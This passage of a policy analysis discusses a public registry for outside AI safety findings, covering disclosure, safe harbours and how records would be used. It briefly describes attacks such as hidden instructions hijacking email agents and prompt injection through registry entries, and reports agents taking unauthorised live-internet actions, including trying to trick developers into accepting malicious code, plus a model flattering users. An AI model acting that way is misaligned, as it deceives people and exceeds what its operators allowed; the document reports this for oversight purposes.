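*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which infers private information from indirect signals. The researchers began notifying the 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. The researchers followed up several times with the companies that didn't respond, and waited until November to publish.

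*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) examines how attackers can use instructions hidden in messages to take over AI agents that read and send email. All four makers of agent frameworks (toolkits for building such agents) acknowledged the flaw, but only 18 of the 63 companies with finished email apps did. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, which the researchers withheld because publishing them could have pointed attackers to apps that were still vulnerable.

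Both groups reported technical attacks and included demonstrations, and Microsoft's security team helped the first group reach other companies. A stranger reporting bad medical advice would probably get fewer replies, but neither study measured that. Piao and colleagues read policies without testing them, and found that 65% of those that mentioned AI flaws promised a response within a stated time or something similar, compared with 31% of the rest.

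Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons in Google's product. They could mark an answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgment and had nowhere to explain the method that produced the answer. The dosing tester would have to press the button 12 times and would have no way to report that 12 of 60 answers were dangerous.

Testers who get slow replies or none have a reason to use public pressure, which can work. Anthropic set up its open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think public pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic has no equally open channel for biological and chemical weapons. Social media creates pressure faster than a new registry, which has few readers. A tester could also file the finding in the registry and link the post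 to the record.

### Terms of service, bans and the law

Testing can break the rules that users agree to when they open an account. Longpre and Appel note that terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a broad reading of those terms could cover ordinary safety research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even trying to get harmful output violates developers' usage policies. One policy in Piao and colleagues' sample prohibits any action that "could potentially harm our LLM systems", so testers must guess what the company would consider harmful.

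A ban is the easiest penalty for a company to impose because it doesn't require going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) accuses AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. A banned volunteer could lose a tool they use at work, and the ban would also prevent the June retest.

A public record makes it easier for the developer to ban a tester, even one who files anonymously. The developer can search its logs for the exact wording of the 60 questions and find the account that asked them. The registry could publish only a sample of the transcripts, but then readers would have less evidence to check. It might be fairer to let testers choose, and to tell them that removing their name won't hide them from the developer.

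Criminal prosecution is a more remote danger. The main US law against computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access without authorization. In 2022 the Department of Justice said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under this law. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, a company that runs bounties, welcomed the policy but said it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

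US copyright law generally forbids researchers from getting around technical barriers. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a new exemption for research on bias and similar problems in generative AI. It thought the obstacles researchers described came mostly from the platforms' control over accounts and access.

The dosing tester typed 60 ordinary questions into a public app, so they face little risk under either law. Someone who ran 3,000 questions through a script, or used a jailbreak, would face greater risk. This matters for a registry because larger tests give better evidence.

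### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish researchers who follow its rules. Longpre and Appel propose that developers refrain from legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke those rules. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer of foundation models (large models that other products build on) offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

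Partial protection was more common. Piao and colleagues found some kind of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that did not. But a policy often protects only the research it covers, so a tester who reports a jailbreak or a false answer may get no protection if the policy excludes that kind of finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also raise this problem.

On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if somebody else makes a claim over authorised work. They can display a banner on their HackerOne page so that researchers know about the promise before they start.

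It isn't clear which AI developers had adopted the AI safe harbour by late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment when it launched. In HackerOne's record of an older Anthropic disclosure programme, the programme is listed as protected under the 2022 safe harbour for security research, but the field for the AI version is empty. Anthropic has since closed that programme and moved reports to a bounty, which may have different terms. A registry could help testers by listing each developer's current promise next to its products.

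### Evaluators who need access and privacy

Professional evaluators could supply better evidence than most volunteers, but they often depend on the companies they would criticise. OpenAI, for example, vets the outside testers in its network and commissions their work, according to CyberScoop. Some work as little as five to 10 hours a year and would lose little income if OpenAI stopped calling them, but an organisation built around testing unreleased models has much more to lose.

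Barton-Cooper and Gleave, whose FAR.AI is one such organisation, describe developers who listen but dispute how serious a finding is and decide alone when to update their safeguards. This friction falls well short of retaliation. Documented cases of a developer withdrawing access after criticism are hard to find, perhaps because it seldom happens or because evaluators are careful not to provoke it.

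Evaluators also have reasons to keep their tests private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that a model may do well on questions that were in its training data without having become any better in general. Publishing how a test is scored creates a similar problem, because developers can build a model to meet the measure. They describe the conflict with sets. Let P be what each side wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other side, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

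P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

In the dosing case, the tester needs to know the exact version of the assistant, which the developer may not want to reveal. The developer needs the 60 questions to find the fault, but the tester wants to reuse them in June.

A public registry makes the tester's half of this problem worse because every developer can read the questions. The tester could publish 30 questions, keep the other 30 private, and put their hash in the log. But the first developer already has all 60, because the tester sent them through its app. Bucknall and colleagues consider cryptography and special hardware as ways to prevent this, but most filers could not use either. A tester checking medicine doses could more easily write new questions from a list of drugs. A test of advanced biology or hacking may take specialists months to write, so its owners would probably file a summary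 and keep the questions private.

### AI agents as filers

An AI agent doesn't need a bounty, and it can repeat a test far more often than a volunteer. It could put the 60 dosing questions to five assistants every week and notice within days if one got worse. This would help find rare flaws, which take hundreds of questions to detect, and flaws in unpopular products that nobody else tests.

Somebody still has to read the answers. Asking five assistants 60 questions each a week would produce 15,600 answers a year. At the earlier estimate of 12 answers an hour, a pharmacist would need 1,300 hours to read them all. A language model could reduce that to 260 hours by picking out the suspicious fifth, but the pharmacist would never see any dangerous answers it missed.

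Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for software flaws, has produced more than 23,000 findings and 126 published entries, according to Joos, or about one entry for every 180 findings. The unpublished findings could include duplicates, minor bugs and reports that still await a decision, so they weren't necessarily wrong. But a registry that received 23,000 findings and could check only a few hundred would have to leave nearly all of them at the "claimed" grade.

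Agents may also do things their operators didn't ask for. According to the AI Incident Database, agents reportedly took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in British government security tests from late July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In many of the 17, the agent allegedly tried to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code. An agent assigned to test an assistant and file the results could likewise break into something or invent a result, and the registry's staff would need to know who was responsible.

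The registry should therefore accept agents' findings only under the name of a person or organisation that has read them. It could also limit each filer to perhaps 10 unchecked findings at a time, and combine repeated tests of one assistant into a single record with dated results. In the discussion that Stanley took part in, another developer suggested that people who use AI to find flaws should also use it to write a possible patch. Similarly, a safety registry could require an agent's operator to supply a second test, with new questions, before anyone at the registry reads the first.

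Software makers have so far coped with the extra reports better than the complaints suggest. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in vulnerability research, includes a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives companies 120 days to fix a flaw. Among the flaws companies fixed, the median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. It rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 cases. Some companies also now ship fixes at a much higher rate. A registry of safety findings might have only one part-time employee and a subject expert such as a pharmacist, while software companies have engineers, automated tests and a commercial reason to keep up.

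## Who would read the records, and what would change

Once a finding is on record, each kind of reader has a different decision to make, and often only a short time in which the record could affect it.

### Four kinds of reader

| Reader | Decision a record could change | When the reader has to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to repair the assistant, and how soon | While engineers are planning the next version |
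| Deployer, such as a hospital | Whether to buy the assistant, limit its use or switch it off | Before signing the contract, then before each update |
| Regulator or insurer | Whether to investigate, or whether to offer cover and at what price | When several reports point to one product, or before a policy starts or renews |
| Member of the public | Whether to follow the assistant's advice | Before taking the medicine |

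Suppose the hospital signs a three-year contract on 1 May. If the dosing record appears on 20 April, the pharmacist can still argue for a different assistant. If it appears in June, the hospital has already committed the money, but she can ask it to block dosing questions on its own computers.

A patient who asks an app about a painkiller won't search a registry first. A warning could reach that patient only inside the app, and the developer or deployer decides what appears there. So most of the public would benefit only if one of the registry's other readers acted.

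### From a record to a safer product

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, examined eight American disclosure systems, which force organisations to publish facts about themselves. They describe how such a system works as a cycle:

1. A disclosure system requires organisations to report.
2. New information reaches the public.
3. Users notice the information and weigh it.
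4. Users act differently.
5. The organisation notices that they have, and works out why.
6. The organisation responds.

The cycle can finish without doing any good. A shopper who reads nutrition labels and chooses biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat has changed her behaviour without lowering her risk of heart disease. Fung and colleagues say that such a system has effects but isn't effective.

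Their main conclusion is that information works when it fits into decisions people already make. People have to find it valuable and understand it, and it has to reach them at the right time and place in a usable format. For example, Los Angeles restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, where customers see it while deciding whether to go in.

Requiring hospitals to disclose errors had little effect in the United States. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and several states then made disclosure mandatory. But experts had to investigate to tell an error from an unavoidable bad outcome, and some key records were kept in county courthouses. Most patients ignored hospital report cards and asked their doctors and families instead.

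*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studied 18 disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. These policies mostly cover facts that a government requires companies to publish in a standard form, while a registry of outside findings would depend on volunteers. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a chapter of the same book, argues that essentially the same cycle applies when users supply some of the information.

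### Where the cycle could break for AI

The pharmacist has to see the dosing record before the hospital chooses a product. Hospitals buy through committees, supplier questionnaires and contracts, so adding a request to the questionnaire ("List every registry record about this product and your reply to it") would probably do more than advertising the registry. A doctor who opens the assistant between patients would need a notice on the screen.

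The record also has to be able to change a reader's choice. Fung and colleagues found that labels on hazardous chemicals had little impact at work, partly because workers could seldom change jobs or working conditions. A nurse whose hospital has already picked an AI assistant is in a similar position. The hospital's purchasing committee has more freedom, but it can use that freedom only if it knows how the alternatives perform on the same questions.

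If the hospital chooses another product, the developer may see only a lost sale and assume the price was too high. The pharmacist could prevent this by citing the record's number when she turns the product down. A developer with millions of individual users would struggle to trace a small drop in use to one finding.

Developers can respond to a published finding without fixing the underlying problem. Fung and colleagues mention factories that may have replaced the chemicals they had to report with unlisted and perhaps more toxic ones. An AI developer could likewise correct only the answers to the published questions, or block every question about medicines. Either change would improve the next test result without giving patients reliable advice.

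Companies sometimes act before records about them are published. American manufacturers promised large cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures on their emissions became public. A developer that expects outsiders to publish dosing tests might run its own before release. This could be a registry's most useful effect, but it would be hard to measure because flaws that developers fixed early would never appear in the records.

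### Disclosure and software patches

Software provides some evidence on whether developers respond to publicity. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) followed vulnerabilities over time and estimated that disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment.

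The two-and-a-half-fold increase is in the daily chance of a patch, not in the number of flaws patched. If a vendor has a 1% chance each day of releasing a patch for a flaw that only it knows about, it will have patched half of such flaws after about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, it takes about 28 days.

In 2016, The Shape of Code, a blog about software data, replotted the study's data as a curve showing how long flaws survived. It dates the data to 2001–2003. The raw curve didn't match the popular belief that publicity brings faster patches. This mismatch alone doesn't refute the study's estimate, because the public and private groups may contain different kinds of flaw. If researchers keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fix those first, patches will come faster after private reports even if secrecy doesn't speed them up. A statistical model can adjust for severity, but only to the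 extent that severity was measured accurately.

The result may also be too optimistic for AI behaviour. Publishing a software flaw puts the vendor's customers in more danger until the patch arrives. The dosing finding gives attackers little to use, so the developer is under less pressure to fix it. A software patch is also a definite event with a date, while a dosing filter might only make dangerous answers rarer.

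### Who read SaferProducts.gov

The US product safety database, whose rules give companies notice and a right to comment, also shows how hard it is to attract readers. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers the database's first two years. The office asked 37 consumers in Washington, Dallas and San Francisco to search the site and file mock reports. None had heard of the site, and only about a third knew of the agency that runs it. Twenty found it easy to use, and most said they would use it again.

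GAO acknowledges that 37 people can't represent the country. The site had more than 100,000 visits a month from June 2011, with a peak of about 238,000 in November 2012, but the agency's main website had almost 10 times as many. The agency collected no data on who searched the database and couldn't distinguish new visitors from returning ones. GAO therefore couldn't answer Congress's question of whether a broad range of the public used the site.

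Officials had about $50,000 for public service announcements in 2012, but told GAO that a campaign at prime viewing times could cost $700,000 to $1 million. A volunteer registry would have less money and cover a more obscure subject.

Companies and specialists are easier to reach. The Consumer Federation of America (2018) found manufacturers' comments on 53% of the reports, so many companies at least read what people filed about them. Consumer Reports, which tests products, told the agency that it uses the database for safety research, journalism and advocacy. A shopper who never visits SaferProducts.gov may still avoid a dangerous heater because a journalist read about it there. An AI registry should probably try to attract journalists, hospital pharmacists' associations and testing groups before the general public.

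### Restaurant grades

Restaurant grades are the most famous case of disclosure apparently improving health. Los Angeles County introduced them in January 1998. In a 2003 study, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores then rose by about 5%, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more money, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

To separate the effect of grades from other changes, they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illness with other digestive disorders. The idea, with F for the logarithm of foodborne admissions and D for the same figure for other digestive disorders, is

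effect = (change in F in Los Angeles − change in F elsewhere) − (change in D in Los Angeles − change in D elsewhere)

The calculation is valid only if, after adjusting for other digestive disorders, foodborne illness would have followed parallel trends in Los Angeles and elsewhere without the grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, checked this by extending the hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009. They reproduced the original result, but also found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had earlier hit Southern California. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling when grading began.

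Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern California counties, where restaurant grading had not changed, and found nearly the same "effect". They also objected that the original equation made both kinds of illness follow the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they removed that restriction and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in their reply of the same title, stood by their conclusion. They agreed that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but still found it pronounced compared with central and northern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether one county's grades could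 have immediately cut illness by 20% across the whole region.

The outbreak is the better explanation because it accounts for the fall in counties without new grades and doesn't require any spillover. That doesn't show grades are useless. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader warn that sounder designs lack the power to detect even substantial effects, because a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions. They also did not re-examine the findings about inspection scores and customers.

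More recent evidence comes from New York City. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that the city's salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state in 2011–2015, compared with 2006–2010. This is encouraging, but it again compares places that may differ in other ways. Grades can also become less reliable over time. The Transparency Policy Project, a Harvard research group, cites evidence that inspectors became more lenient, as well as evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scores in New York.

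Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after the 2003 study, and officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. People promoting an AI registry could make the same mistake by citing a drop in reported harm after it opened. The registry's operators would be wise to choose the comparison in advance. For example, they could publish a random selection of findings immediately and the rest after a delay, then retest all the assistants. The delay would have to be short enough not to endanger users.

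### Evidence from AI

Findings by outside researchers have led companies to fix AI systems. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong 21% to 35% of the time for darker-skinned women. All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, tested the new versions and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points.

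Amazon's program, which the first study hadn't covered, still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's, also not covered, misclassified 22.5%. The gap between these companies and those the study named suggests that naming companies helped, but nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's earlier error rates, so the before-and-after comparison is incomplete. OpenAI reacted faster in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of users posting examples of the model flattering them and praising bad ideas. Both cases got a lot of press coverage, and an entry in a little-known registry would put much less pressure on a company.

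It is harder to say whether buyers look anything up. Weixin Liang and colleagues added detailed documentation to 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or none, and weekly downloads tended to rise, which suggests that some people choosing a model respond to documentation. But those pages described what a model was for and how to use it, whereas a safety finding is a reason not to download it. Surveys of reporting forms don't measure how often hospitals check incident databases before buying.

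*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya from the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that organisations hesitate to deploy models when they can't tell how trustworthy they are. It also found little evidence that organisations share summaries of their own monitoring results. If this is right, buyers want information that developers rarely supply, which would give a registry an audience. But buyers who want this information still might not check a registry before signing a contract.

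Existing rules could get some developers into the habit of checking a registry. European law requires a medical device maker's plan for monitoring products already on sale to draw on relevant databases and registers, and on public information about similar devices. If the dosing assistant counted as a medical device, its maker would have good reason to search a registry of AI findings. A general-purpose chatbot that its developer doesn't market for medical use would probably fall outside the rule, even if thousands of patients used it for medical purposes.

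Regulators could also use the records without new powers over AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that reports of harm would let existing authorities address some problems and would show where no authority has the power to act. For example, if five independent testers reproduced the same fault in dosing advice that a company advertised, a medicines regulator might investigate.

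Insurers that sold cover for AI errors would want the records, though they would also need to know how many people used each product. Others may have no use for the records, because standard forms for American liability policies have included optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026, and an insurer that excludes every such product doesn't need to compare them.

### Counts and empty pages

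People who do read the records may draw the wrong conclusion. GAO asked its testers to compare two products on SaferProducts.gov, one with search results and one with none. Almost all had difficulty interpreting the lack of results, and some assumed it meant the product was safe.

In an invented example of the problem, testers asked each of three assistants a different number of dosing questions. The last row uses the same Wilson interval as before.

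| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings on its page | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Questions testers asked | 3,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Dangerous answers | 60 | 5 | None known |
| Observed rate | 2% | 10% | Unknown |
| 95% range | 1.6% to 2.6% | 4% to 21% | Unknown |

Dividing the number of findings by the number of questions shows that A is probably much safer than B, and that nobody knows anything about C. Someone who only counted findings would choose C and avoid A. A popular assistant attracts more testers, so its page will usually be longer even if it is the safest of the three.

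A failure rate calculated from the registry is reliable only if testers also file results when nothing goes wrong. Suppose 100 people each ask an assistant 20 questions, and 2% of its answers are dangerous. Together they will see about 40 dangerous answers in 2,000. The chance that any one tester sees at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If only those 33 or so people file, the registry will contain about 40 dangerous answers out of 660, or 6%, which is three times the true rate.

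If the registry accepts clean results, a developer's friends could submit thousands of easy questions to bring the rate down. The registry should require transcripts for clean results too, and calculate each rate only from comparable questions, without combining ordinary patients' questions with attempts to trick the assistant.

The way a page displays its records can reduce these mistakes:

- An empty page should read "No tests on record", never "No problems found".
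- Beside each finding, the page should give the number of questions, the date and the version, if known.
- Search results should be in order of date or seriousness, without a total count or league table.
- A search with no match should suggest other spellings and product names. GAO noted that SaferProducts.gov lacked this feature.
- A rate from a small test should appear with its range, in words if necessary ("between 4 and 21 answers in 100").

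Even with these rules, any figure calculated across the whole registry would reflect how cases came to light, so it couldn't be treated as a survey result. Kumar and colleagues give the same warning about their catalogue of agent failures.

### Software that reads the records

A deployer can use software to check for updates instead of relying on a busy pharmacist to look up each one. Security teams already do this. According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, the National Vulnerability Database feeds automatic scanners and the frameworks that organisations use to check their compliance with security rules. SaferProducts.gov also offers app developers a feed of its reports.

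A hospital's software could work like this:

1. It keeps a list of the hospital's AI products and their versions.
2. Before an update, it searches the registry for the new version and earlier ones under the same name.
3. If another party has reproduced a serious finding about the new version, it holds the update and alerts the pharmacist.
4. If the finding is only a claim, it alerts her but lets the update proceed.
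5. If there are no tests, it notes that and doesn't treat the update as approved.

This solves the timing problem, because the record arrives just before the decision. It works best with open-weight models, because the hospital controls the files and can compare hashes. When a developer changes a hosted assistant, the hospital can't hold the update, and its software can only restrict the assistant afterwards or switch to another one.

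Software vulnerability registries also miss some flaws. The Atlantic Council points to cloud services, where providers don't fully disclose flaws that customers needn't do anything to fix. A flaw without a CVE number can't enter the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using, which held 1,551 entries in March 2026. The developer of a hosted AI assistant can likewise repair it without telling anyone.

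False records would do more damage if software acted on them. A program that blocked everything with a severity score above 9 would have acted on some of the invented SQLite flaws. A competitor could exploit such a rule by filing a frightening claim just before a rival's release. If the hospital used a language model to read the records, an attacker could hide instructions to the model in a finding's description. It would be safer if the software acted only on fixed fields, such as the version and the grade of evidence, and a person read the description.

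An automatic rule can also keep a worse product in use. A rule that blocked any version with a confirmed dosing flaw would reject the safer June version of the dosing assistant and leave the hospital running the March one. The software therefore has to compare the new version with the one it would replace.
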